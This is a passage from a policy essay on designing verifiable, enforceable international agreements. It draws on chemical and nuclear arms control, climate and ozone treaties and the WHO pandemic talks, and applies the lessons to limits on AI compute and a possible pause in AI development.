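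In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Its subjects include compliance and verification (CBW Events, 2026), and its mandate extends to "possible legally-binding measures" (United Nations, 2026). Progress has been slow. At the group's eighth session, in February 2026, delegates agreed on a paragraph about enlarging the convention's small support unit but left the number of new staff blank (CBW Events, 2026). The United Nations timetable sets a tenth session for 7 to 11 December 2026. The group's recommendations will go to the next review conference, after which a verification system would still need years of negotiation.

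The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its 193 members to declare any chemical weapons and the industrial plants that handle listed chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects both, and by July 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in all.

Chemical weapons are better suited to inspection because armies have little other use for the chemicals, so few military secrets are at risk. Many commercial secrets are, however, and firms pressed for protection. During an inspection, a plant may cover equipment unrelated to the treaty. Inspectors can also set their analysers to report only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so that they do not learn a firm's other recipes. In 1984, while the treaty was still being negotiated, the US Defense Department wanted unimpeded access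 to all government facilities. Coe and Vaynman record that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department and the intelligence agencies objected that the United States could not itself accept such access.

Syria tested the system much harder. It joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other states removed and destroyed. Inspectors soon reported gaps in the declaration. Government forces kept using chlorine as a weapon, which Syria could legally hold for water treatment and industry. In 2017 they used sarin at Khan Shaykhun. That November, Russia vetoed an extension of the mandate of the international team that had blamed the Syrian government. In 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights. After President Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated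 that there might be more than a hundred undeclared sites to examine.

The inspectors missed much of what Syria was hiding, but they gave other governments good reason to disbelieve its declaration years before Assad fell. The response to their findings was even weaker than the detection.

Small quantities are harder to detect. In September 2017 the OPCW announced that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Six months later somebody used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, against a former Russian spy in England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the poisoning of Alexei Navalny. A system that can find an arsenal large enough for a war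 may still miss enough poison for an assassination. That limit is tolerable for chemical weapons, but it may not be for a pathogen that spreads by itself, since a single flask might start an epidemic.

### What New START's inspectors did

New START capped the United States and Russia each at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Satellite images show how many silos and submarines a country has, but not how many warheads a missile carries. The treaty therefore allowed each side up to eighteen short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons.

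At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile to check, and the hosts could not predict the choice. The hosts opened the missile's nose and showed the warheads under covers, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. One check reveals little, but if a fifth of a country's missiles carried more warheads than it had declared, ten random checks would have an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

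Under New START, the United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons. They paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to resume them, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty but promised to respect the limits. The United States then withheld its own data in response. By the time the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, there had been no inspections for almost six years.

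The expiry of New START removed the last legal limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals. Each side can still use satellites and other intelligence, and will probably notice new silos or submarines, which take years to build. Adding warheads to existing missiles is quicker and much harder to see, so both sides now rely on estimates of how many have been added. Russia offered in September 2025 to stay within the limits for another year, but without inspections the same uncertainty would have remained.

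### What limits on AI would have to cover

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone because the difference between military and civilian systems may lie in their code, and both armies and businesses are adopting AI widely. They suggest limiting how states use such technologies instead of whether they possess them. As they acknowledge, other states can then respond only after the harm is done. This doesn't help if the first use could be catastrophic.

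The computers used to train AI are easier to observe than the code, because the most advanced systems depend on large numbers of specialized chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity.

| What a limit covers | What others can observe | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Output of a few factories; shipments and owners | Customers and production methods |
| Data centres | Buildings, cooling equipment, electricity use | Other work at the same site |
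| Use of compute | Records of training runs; power and network activity | Model designs and military or commercial tasks |
| Research | Staff, funding and publications | Almost anything a laboratory knows |

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the verification of such an agreement into three problems. They start from a compute threshold, the amount of computing power above which a state could violate the agreement. Inspectors must prevent misuse of the chips they already monitor, bring all new chips under monitoring, and find existing chips that nobody declared. They found that the eight proposals they reviewed focus more on monitored chips than on new and undeclared ones.

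If researchers learn to build dangerous systems with less computing power, the threshold has to fall. Koopmanschap and Barten define the *enforcement breaking point* of a policy as the threshold at which the policy stops working. Two of the three problems look manageable even as the threshold falls. Inspectors can switch off a monitored data centre of any size as a last resort. Very few companies can make advanced chips or the equipment and memory they require, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory, at least until simpler chips can also be used to build dangerous systems.

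Finding undeclared chips is likely to fail first. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has located 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, leaving 4.5 million without a named company. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments could presumably do better.

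If a dangerous system needs 100,000 such chips today and that number halves every year, it would fall to the range where satellite detection becomes unreliable in a little over three years. An agreement that required states to declare their chips at the start, while large sites were still necessary, would leave far fewer to find later.

Koopmanschap and Barten are optimistic about monitored chips, but they assess only technical feasibility and set aside objections based on sovereignty or commerce. Those objections include the whole security side of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. An inspector with continuous access to a data centre might learn about military plans or copy a model worth billions. Methods that confirm how chips were used without revealing the work itself could reduce the risk, but their reliability against a determined state is unproven.

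Research is the hardest to check. The taxonomy includes little beyond interviews, whistleblower protection and tracking where researchers work. Yet research lowers the computing power required, so an agreement that doesn't restrict it may fail sooner. Restricting it would mean monitoring people and ideas, which are small, mobile and useful for almost everything.

### How to design the monitoring

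Negotiators should first choose something to observe that is necessary for the forbidden activity, hard to replace and easy to distinguish from what is permitted. They can sometimes make the distinction easier by also restricting a harmless activity. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles so that inspectors didn't have to tell army lorries from civilian ones, but at an absurd economic cost. Requiring all large groups of AI chips to be kept in registered data centres applies the same idea at a lower cost.

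The next step is to work out how soon a violation must be detected. If a state would need twelve months to build a decisive weapon and the others would need five to respond, they must detect the violation within seven. Monthly inspections that each have a 30 per cent chance of detecting it would have about a 92 per cent chance of doing so by then, provided the chances are independent. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly aims to detect the diversion of bomb-ready material within one month, and allows up to a year for material that needs much more processing. For AI the required time may shorten as systems improve, so the treaty should specify who recalculates it and how often.

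Negotiators should next list the measures that would meet that deadline and choose the one that reveals least. They should prefer satellites and purchase records to visits, and a sensor that gives a yes-or-no result to an engineer taking notes. A neutral inspectorate can help if it reports only whether a state is complying, though Iraq's experience shows that a rival's spies can badly damage an inspectorate's neutrality. The host should also move unrelated secrets away from the inspected site before the treaty takes effect. If every adequate measure reveals too much, negotiators should change the limit or the object it applies to instead of signing anyway.

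Finally, states should test a verification measure before they sign the agreement. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of checking a limit on their size. The limit came from a 1974 treaty that neither side had ratified, partly because of disputes over verification. The two countries agreed on new verification terms in 1990, and the treaty came into force that year. A trial for any new agreement should have two teams of examiners. One team looks for a planted violation within the required time, and the other uses the same data to learn as much as it can about the host's unrelated secrets. The measure is ready only if the first team succeeds and the second finds nothing that would help in a war.

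## Make cheating and staying out cost more than they gain

Inspectors may catch a state cheating, but other governments still have to make it stop. They also have to deal with states that never signed the agreement and so have broken no promise.

The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had both problems. The United States never ratified it. Canada did, and promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were 25 per cent above it. Canada left the treaty in 2012 without penalty.

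If a treaty penalizes only cheating or only staying out, a government can often switch to whichever is not penalized. Negotiators can avoid both problems by asking for very little, but that defeats the treaty's purpose. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, therefore argues that a treaty must attract members and make them comply while still requiring them to change their behavior substantially. After the United States rejected Kyoto, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for their forests as a condition of ratifying. The other parties agreed, which kept the two countries in but weakened the treaty.

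### Why a self-enforcing treaty tends to stay small

No court can enforce treaties between states, so the treaties have to be self-enforcing. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) modelled such treaties in two ways and concluded that they achieve little when many countries share the resource being protected.

Suppose, for example, that there are 100 identical states. Each state that restrains itself gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1, but also loses 3.5. If only one state restrains itself, it therefore has a net loss of 2.5. States that join a treaty decide together whether to restrain themselves, and do so only if they gain as a group.

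| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 50 | 46.5 | 50 | 49 |
| 100 | 96.5 | – | 99 |

The treaty is stable only with four members. If one of four members leaves, the other three would each lose 0.5 by carrying on, so they stop, and the leaver gets nothing. If one of five leaves, the other four still gain by carrying on, so the leaver gets 4 without contributing. The four members of the stable treaty gain 0.5 each, while the 96 outsiders gain 4 each. All the states together gain 386 out of a possible 9,650, or 4 per cent.

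Members of a full treaty could threaten to abandon it if anyone left, as with a minimum participation clause, but the threat would be hard to believe because each of the other 99 states would lose 95.5 by carrying it out.

The exact size of a stable group depends on the cost of cutting emissions. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, assumes that each further cut costs more than the last, and finds that if countries are identical, only groups of two or three are stable, however many countries there are. As a group grows, each member has to cut more, so it saves more by leaving. Ten such countries would form five pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient level.

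These results assume that states are identical, that they cannot pay one another to join, and that members keep their word. They also assume that each additional state's restraint adds the same benefit, which is not true near a known threshold. Barrett's second model allows retaliation in later rounds, but this helps less than one might expect because the model excludes punishments that members would prefer to cancel when the time came.

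### Penalties that states would actually impose

In the example, a state gains 2.5 by leaving the full treaty. A penalty of 2.5 on outsiders would cancel that gain, and a larger one would make staying in the better choice. The penalty needed is small compared with the 96.5 that each member gains from the treaty.

The members still have to impose the penalty. Suppose they refuse to trade with outsiders, and an outsider loses 0.05 for each refusal. An outsider facing 99 members loses 4.95 and would rather join, but one facing 20 members loses only 1 and stays out. With fewer than 50 members, states have reason to leave, and with more than 50 they have reason to join. A clause that delayed the treaty until more than 50 states had ratified it would keep the first ones from having to act too early.

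The penalty has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which the problem is getting enough states to act together. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) likewise conclude that linking trade to a public good produces, at best, a coordination game. This is still an improvement on a prisoner's dilemma. In a 2016 talk, Barrett described the international system as "very bad at enforcement" but "very good at coordination", and asked why negotiators kept relying on voluntary contributions.

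Suppose each refusal to trade also lowers the refusing member's payoff by 0.05. If there is only one outsider and the refusals lead it to join, members come out ahead, because each gains 1. But each member would rather keep trading while the others refuse, so the treaty has to require all of them to take part. If thirty states stay out, each member loses 1.5 by refusing to trade with them, and the temptation to give up grows. Heavier penalties deter more if states believe they will be imposed, but Barrett points out that they are usually less credible.

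The Kyoto Protocol's penalty for exceeding an emissions limit could not work. A state that emitted 100 tonnes too much between 2008 and 2012 would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But its limit for that period could not be set without its consent, so it could insist on a looser one, or accept the new limit and miss that too. The other members could suspend a violator's right to trade emission permits, but this would have hurt some of them too. Excluding a large seller would have raised the price for buyers, and excluding a large buyer would have lowered it for sellers.

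The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a better way of enforcing its own rules. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and WTO panels ruled against them. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including Florida citrus fruit, to begin in December 2003, less than a year before a presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due. As the injured party, the EU had its own reasons to carry out the threat. Trade suits this kind of enforcement because a state can close its market to a single violator, but it can't exclude a single violator from the benefits of a stable climate.

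### How the Montreal Protocol changed the incentives

States that signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 agreed to limit their production and consumption of ozone-destroying chemicals. They also banned trade in these chemicals, and in products containing them, with countries that did not join. A country that stayed out would lose export markets for goods such as refrigerators, and would have trouble buying the chemicals if it did not make them.

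The ban was credible because it served the states that would impose it. If production moved to non-parties, the parties would lose business and get little protection for the ozone layer. Barrett reports that they never had to impose the ban because the threat was enough. The parties had also planned to ban goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, but dropped the idea after experts judged it impractical.

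Poorer countries had looser limits at first but had to reach the same end-points as rich ones. From 1990, rich countries paid poorer countries' costs of complying through a Multilateral Fund, which had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. China and India, which had held back, joined in 1991 and 1992. They faced the trade ban as well as the offer of money, so we cannot tell from their decisions which mattered more.

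Industry had less reason to resist than it first appeared, because the companies that made the old chemicals were the best placed to develop and sell replacements. The treaty created a market for these while closing the old one. All countries stood to suffer from a thinner ozone layer, mainly through skin cancer, and the substitutes were fairly cheap.

The parties have phased out about 98 per cent of the chemicals. In 2022 the treaty's scientific panel projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Many of the chemicals also warm the climate, and Barrett cites a 2007 estimate that the Montreal Protocol had already cut greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as Kyoto was meant to. Use of the chemicals would have fallen somewhat anyway, since the United States had banned most aerosol uses in 1978,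 but it is hard to believe that poorer countries would have abandoned them so quickly on their own.

A treaty on a dangerous military technology would lack much of this.

| What helped in Montreal | The military case |
|---|---|
| A trade ban that took away something outsiders wanted and protected the members' own cuts | Rivals already refuse to sell each other their best weapons, and wider sanctions also hurt the states imposing them |
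| A fund that paid poorer countries' costs | Money can help a poor state guard a laboratory, but it won't buy out a great power seeking a decisive lead |
| Substitutes that did the same job | A weapon is valuable because rivals lack it, though defences and alliances can replace some of what it provides |
| Harm that reached everyone | A state may expect the harm to fall mainly on its enemies |

The feature of the ozone treaty that would be hardest to replace is the substitute for the banned chemicals. In the 100-state example, suppose that leaving the treaty also brought a military lead worth 50. The gain from leaving would rise from 2.5 to 52.5, more than ten times the heaviest trade penalty available. States threatened by a new weapon would have a stronger motive to punish its owner than states have to punish a country that damages the ozone layer, but the owner could threaten them in return.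 Trade penalties are more likely to work against weaker states that depend on the enforcers, judging by the record of nuclear sanctions.

### A climate club

Nordhaus proposed using trade to hold together a climate treaty, which would be much more expensive to carry out than the ozone treaty. Members of his climate club would each keep a domestic carbon price above an agreed minimum and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff is meant to make joining attractive, so it doesn't need to match the carbon released in making each product.

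He tested the idea in a model of 15 regions, with four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the four carbon prices.

| Minimum carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if every region joins | What the tariff achieved |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All the possible gains from cooperation at 3% or more |
| $25 | 18% | All the possible gains at 3% or more |
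| $50 | 36% | Nearly all the possible gains at 5% or more |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stayed out even at 10%, and smaller tariffs achieved very little |

A very ambitious club can do worse than a moderate one. At medium tariffs, most regions preferred to pay the penalty rather than adopt a carbon price of $100, so the average global carbon price was lower than with a target of $50. Regions with carbon-heavy economies were the most reluctant to join. Canada joined in 88 per cent of all the combinations with a tariff, and South Africa in 45 per cent.

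In an example from Nordhaus, the United States decides whether to join when the other rich countries already have. The carbon price is $25, and the tariff is either zero or 4 per cent. The figures are net benefits in billions of dollars a year.

| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 |
| 4% tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 |

The tariff turns a loss of $8.2 billion from joining into a gain of $44.1 billion. Much of that gain comes from the tariffs the United States would charge outsiders. In the trade models Nordhaus uses, a country that punishes its trading partners with a small tariff benefits at their expense.

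It pays only if the partners do not answer with tariffs of their own. The model assumes they don't, which is the main criticism of the club. Barrett had warned seven years earlier that countries would see blunt trade restrictions as illegitimate if the underlying agreement was unfair, and might start a trade war. By Nordhaus's figures, the United States gains $36.7 billion from trade effects as a member. If retaliation wiped out that whole gain, the country would still do better inside the club, at −$1.2 billion against −$8.6 billion outside. Retaliation would have to cost it another $7.4 billion before it preferred to stay out.

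In that example, however, the United States is joining an established club. The club's founders would do most of their trade with outsiders and face far more retaliation. Nordhaus acknowledges that the tariff would conflict with trade law, and proposes amending the law to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation. But WTO members normally decide by consensus, so the states that expected to pay the tariff could block the amendments.

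Nobody has tried such a club. The G7 founded a body called the Climate Club in 2022, but it has no penalty tariff. The EU's carbon border charge is closer, and Bourany (2024) suggests it could encourage trading partners to adopt their own climate policies. Nordhaus expected little from charges based on carbon content, because they miss most emissions. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 per cent of the electricity it generates, so a border charge would barely affect its coal-fired power stations.

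### Help states comply, or punish them?

Some legal scholars think this focus on penalties is misplaced. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments generally keep their treaties, because they sign agreements that suit them and because following an existing rule is easier than reconsidering every decision. When governments break a rule, it is often because the wording is unclear or because they lack the money, staff or time to carry it out. Punishing them for any of these is expensive and does little good, and what they need is clearer rules, regular reporting and practical help.

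George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance is high because most treaties require states to do little more than they would have done anyway. A treaty that requires more creates a stronger temptation to cheat, so it needs stronger penalties.

Suppose ten states would each build 50 missiles without a treaty. If they agree on a limit of 60 each, all comply and nothing changes. If they agree on a limit of 30 each, and four cheat by building 40 each, compliance falls to 60 per cent, but the total falls from 500 missiles to 340.

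The Kyoto Protocol limited Russia's emissions to their 1990 level. After the collapse of the Soviet economy, Russia's emissions in 2005 were 29 per cent below that level, so it could comply without doing anything. Barrett notes that the earlier Framework Convention on Climate Change had perfect compliance because it did not require any state to cut its emissions.

Downs and his colleagues are more persuasive about limits on weapons that could give a state a decisive lead, because a government that breaks such a limit is unlikely to have misread the text. Chayes and Chayes are more persuasive about laboratory safety and similar tasks, where a poor state may want to comply but be unable to. Many cases need both enforcement and help. In 1995 Russia told the other parties to the Montreal Protocol that it would miss the deadline for ending production of ozone-depleting chemicals. The parties supported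 aid to help Russia close its plants, but they also restricted its exports of the chemicals, despite its objections. Donors paid for the closures, and production ended in 2000. Aid alone might have been enough, but the restrictions made it less profitable for Russia to take the money and delay.

By the time the political scientist Beth Simmons reviewed research on treaty violations, scholars were testing particular mechanisms, increasingly with statistics, and had largely stopped arguing over labels such as "enforcement school" and "managerial school".

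### What the statistics show

The broadest test so far gives some support to enforcement. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects. It combined 199 estimates from 82 of them, covering 53 treaties.

| What they compared | What they found |
|---|---|
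| Trade and finance treaties | Consistent effects in the intended direction |
| Environmental, human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security treaties | No significant effect in the intended direction |
| Enforcement mechanisms in those five fields, such as financial sanctions or expulsion | The only design choice that showed promise |
| Complaint, oversight and transparency mechanisms in those five fields | No association with better results |
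| Size of the negotiating forum | Weaker results in larger forums, though the evidence was only suggestive |

A co-author told Nautilus that trade and finance treaties worked with or without formal enforcement. This fits the steel case, since a state hurt by a broken trade promise can often retaliate on its own.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a policy brief by Poirier and Hoffman, concludes that treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort if they lack enforcement mechanisms. This goes further than the evidence, because an average effect near zero can hide a great success such as the Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty. Hoffman and colleagues also converted each result into a Z-statistic, which divides the estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. An effect of 1 with a standard error of 0.25 scores 4, while an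 effect of 10 with a standard error of 8 scores only 1.25. A high score can therefore reflect a large effect or plentiful data, which economists usually have about trade.

The finding on transparency also does not show that inspectors are useless in arms control. The review excluded agreements between only two countries, including the main American and Soviet arms treaties, and it pooled security treaties with those on human rights and shipping. A more cautious reading is that exposure alone rarely changes what governments do. Syria's experience under the Chemical Weapons Convention supports this reading.

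### Who signs, and why it matters

Governments choose which treaties to join, so all such comparisons face the same selection problem as the studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Jana von Stein examined this problem in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), using an article of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. States that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Simmons had found that these states restricted payments less than others did, which suggested that the promise bound them. But states tended to make the promise once their economies could bear it. When von Stein adjusted for hidden differences between states that accepted the article and those that did not, she found that the promise itself had little effect.

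Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same year. They matched signatories with otherwise similar non-signatories and still found that signing made a difference. Both methods depend on assumptions that nobody can fully check. Matching can account only for differences that researchers have measured, while von Stein's method requires assumptions about the differences they haven't.

States choose which treaties include penalties, and this could bias the result on enforcement in either direction. If they accept penalties only in treaties they already intend to keep, those treaties will have good compliance records even if the penalties never change a decision. If they add penalties where the temptation to cheat is greatest, enforcement will look less effective than it is.

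Poirier and Hoffman report that studies found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. They suggest that negotiating and signing change governments' behaviour through social pressure. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to change course. Similarly, the Convention on the Rights of the Child appeared to have the most harmful effects of any treaty in the review, but repressive governments may have signed it for diplomatic credit while their treatment of children was already getting worse.

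The statistics therefore support including enforcement in a treaty, but they do not show how much a particular penalty would help. Estimates for weapons treaties are likely to remain rough because such treaties are few and the worst violations may be secret.

### Three tests for an agreement

Before governments sign, someone outside the negotiating teams should publish a forecast of what each state would do without the agreement. The agreement's effect is the difference between that forecast and what the states then do. A target is a poor replacement for a forecast. In 1988 a conference in Toronto called for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, but by 2004 emissions had risen 32 per cent. Nobody could tell from those two figures whether the climate treaties signed in those years had slowed the rise. Forecasts about weapons are often badly wrong, as the CIA's estimate of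 the first Soviet bomb was, so the forecast should give a range. If the promised limits fall inside that range, the agreement may not require states to do anything they wouldn't have done anyway.

The response to the first serious violation shows whether members will defend the rule when doing so requires sacrifice. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned ozone-destroying chemical, had been rising since about 2012. The next year they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply. The parties to the Montreal Protocol did not need trade penalties, but the violation had gone unnoticed for about six years. The delay did limited damage to the ozone layer, but many weapons programmes could be completed in that time.

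Finally, a treaty's designer should work out how members will share the losses from punishing a violator. Suppose ten members plan to stop buying gas from a violator. One depends on the gas and would lose 8, while the other nine would lose 0.5 each. If upholding the treaty is worth 2 to each member, the dependent member will refuse to take part, and the violator knows this. The total loss is 12.5, or 1.25 each if shared equally. The other nine can equalize the losses by paying the dependent member 0.75 each, and all ten then gain by punishing. They should set the money aside when they sign the treaty, because after a violation each will have a reason to argue that someone else should pay.

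## Be ready before the danger is plain to everyone

Governments may put off designing inspections and penalties until a danger is obvious, since few voters want to pay to prevent a disaster that might never come. Bostrom thinks it may be too late by then.

He divides the delay into stages. Somebody has to explain why the world needs an arrangement and answer objections to it. Governments then have to negotiate terms they can all accept, settle the details and build the institutions to carry them out. Hold-outs and opposition at home can add decades, and by the time one reluctant state is ready to join, another may have changed its mind.

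The time between a clear warning and the last safe moment to act could be much shorter than this. The deadline could even pass before everyone accepts that the danger is real, if the evidence leaves room for denial or if explaining the danger would spread it. In "easy nukes", a government that wanted other countries to restrict glass and batteries could hardly explain why without publishing how to build a bomb.

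Bostrom points out that a state strong enough to impose its will on everybody would already be supplying a weak form of global governance. Imposing a rule would be faster than negotiating one, but this is therefore an option in an emergency only if such a state already exists.

### Does greater danger bring greater will?

An optimist can reply that governments would have been willing to cooperate if nuclear weapons had been more dangerous. The poker-chip experiments give this some support, since by Barrett's formula a large enough loss makes restraint worthwhile even when nobody knows where the threshold is.

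Bostrom calls the hope that states will cooperate once a danger is plain "rather shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization". Even the threat of annihilation during the Cold War brought only limited disarmament. A more dangerous technology might also make defection more tempting, as in his "safe first strike" scenario, so cooperation could become harder even as states become more willing to cooperate.

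The Cold War is an imperfect test, because many officials believed that nuclear weapons kept the peace. They feared nuclear war but did not agree that disarmament was the remedy. But even if the optimist is right about political will, governments still need time to turn it into an agreement.

### How long agreements take

The table counts from two starting points, because Bostrom's argument includes the time it takes to persuade governments to negotiate at all.

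| Agreement | Early warning | Talks on a text began | Opened for signature | In force | From talks to force | From warning to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Hiroshima, 1945 | 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | About 4½ years | About 25 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Gas attack at Ypres, 1915 | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | About 17 years | 82 years |
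| Montreal Protocol | First paper on CFCs and ozone, 1974 | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | About 2 years | About 14½ years |

The starting dates are debatable. Ireland first proposed a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, seven years before the superpowers produced drafts. Governments banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925, long before they banned possession. The Montreal Protocol looks quick partly because states had been negotiating a framework convention on the ozone layer since 1982.

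These three are also all successes. The Conference on Disarmament agreed in 1995 to negotiate a ban on producing nuclear material for bombs, but there is still no treaty. Averaging only the treaties that came into force would therefore make negotiation look faster than it is.

### The Pandemic Agreement

COVID-19 was an enormous warning. It killed around seven million people, according to UN Geneva's *Nations adopt historic pledge to guard against future pandemics* (2025), and nearly brought the world economy to a standstill. The World Health Organization (WHO) called the outbreak a pandemic in March 2020. Its members decided in December 2021 to negotiate an agreement on preventing and handling the next one, and talks began in February 2022.

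The negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2024. A year later, a committee of the World Health Assembly, WHO's decision-making body, approved a text by 124 votes to none. The eleven states that abstained included Russia, Iran, Israel, Italy and Poland, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*. The full Assembly adopted the agreement by consensus the next day, 20 May 2025. States gave up little authority, since the agreement does not allow WHO to order lockdowns or vaccine mandates.

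They also postponed the hardest subject, the sharing of pathogens, to an annex. Under the planned system, states would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and receive some of the vaccines, tests and treatments that others developed from them. States cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex, according to a WHO statement in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). The agreement will then need sixty ratifications.

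Rich countries want users to have anonymous access to pathogens' genetic sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Poorer countries would then hand over their data with no guarantee of getting the resulting vaccines, because nobody could trace who had used the data. This is the hard bargaining that Fearon described, over terms that may last for decades.

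The United States took part in the talks under President Biden, but President Trump ordered its withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and it left a year later. In *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), the US health department (HHS) blamed WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its members' political influence over it. The departure fits Bostrom's warning that one state may change its mind while others are still deciding.

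The annex was due in May 2026, but the negotiators gave themselves another year. That September they still had not agreed on what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that a few delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. The same month, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (Health Policy Watch, 2026) reported the opposite advice from one of the agreement's architects.

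A ninth round of negotiations ended on 13 November with "significant progress" but no annex. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reported that negotiators plan three more rounds between January and March 2027. They hope to finish before the Assembly meets in May. As of December 2026, six years and nine months after WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic, states still cannot sign the agreement.

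A less ambitious reform went faster. WHO's members began work in late 2022 on amendments to the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting outbreaks, and adopted them in June 2024. The amendments took effect in September 2025, except in states that had rejected them, such as the United States. Members could skip several of Bostrom's stages because they already had a treaty to amend and a procedure that counted silence as consent.

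The comparison with weapons has limits. States are arguing over medicines and money, and none of them would gain a decisive military lead by staying out, which should make agreement easier. But the sense of emergency faded with the pandemic, and governments might negotiate faster if the danger were still approaching. They did act quickly on their own, with regulators authorizing the first well-tested vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome.

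### What crises can speed up

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the best-known case of a scare that led to agreement. During it, the United States needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline", which began working in August. In July of that year, American, British and Soviet negotiators took eleven days in Moscow to agree on a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty came into force in October, less than a year after the crisis.

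But the negotiators were finishing work that others had begun. Talks on a test ban had opened in 1958. The United States and Britain proposed a draft of the partial ban in August 1962, two months before the crisis, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Both superpowers had also included better communications in their disarmament proposals earlier that year. The crisis made leaders more willing to accept ideas that had already been proposed. It was probably not the only reason they accepted them, since people were also alarmed by radioactive fallout and the Soviet Union was quarrelling with China.

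The crisis did not settle the hardest question, which was how to check for underground tests. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. The treaty left out underground tests, and the superpowers went on to conduct hundreds of them. France and China refused to join the treaty.

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and by late October a convention requiring states to report such accidents promptly was in force. The drafters could start from guidelines on the subject that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before. The convention also required little of governments beyond a prompt warning.

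Waiting for a crisis to produce a treaty is dangerous because the crisis may itself become the disaster. If each crisis carried a one-in-three chance of nuclear war, Kennedy's lower estimate for the Cuban missile crisis, the world would have only about a 30 per cent chance of avoiding war through three crises. It is better to have modest, checkable proposals ready in case a crisis comes anyway.

### Gan's clock

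Signing an agreement in time may not be enough, because the time available to respond to a violation can shrink even while everyone complies. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses a model to show how this could happen if two countries paused the development of advanced AI. He offers the model as a test for proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

One country leads another by six months. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which Gan calls diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to pick up as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap. The leader's response window is those 12 months minus any time it needs to restart its own programme.

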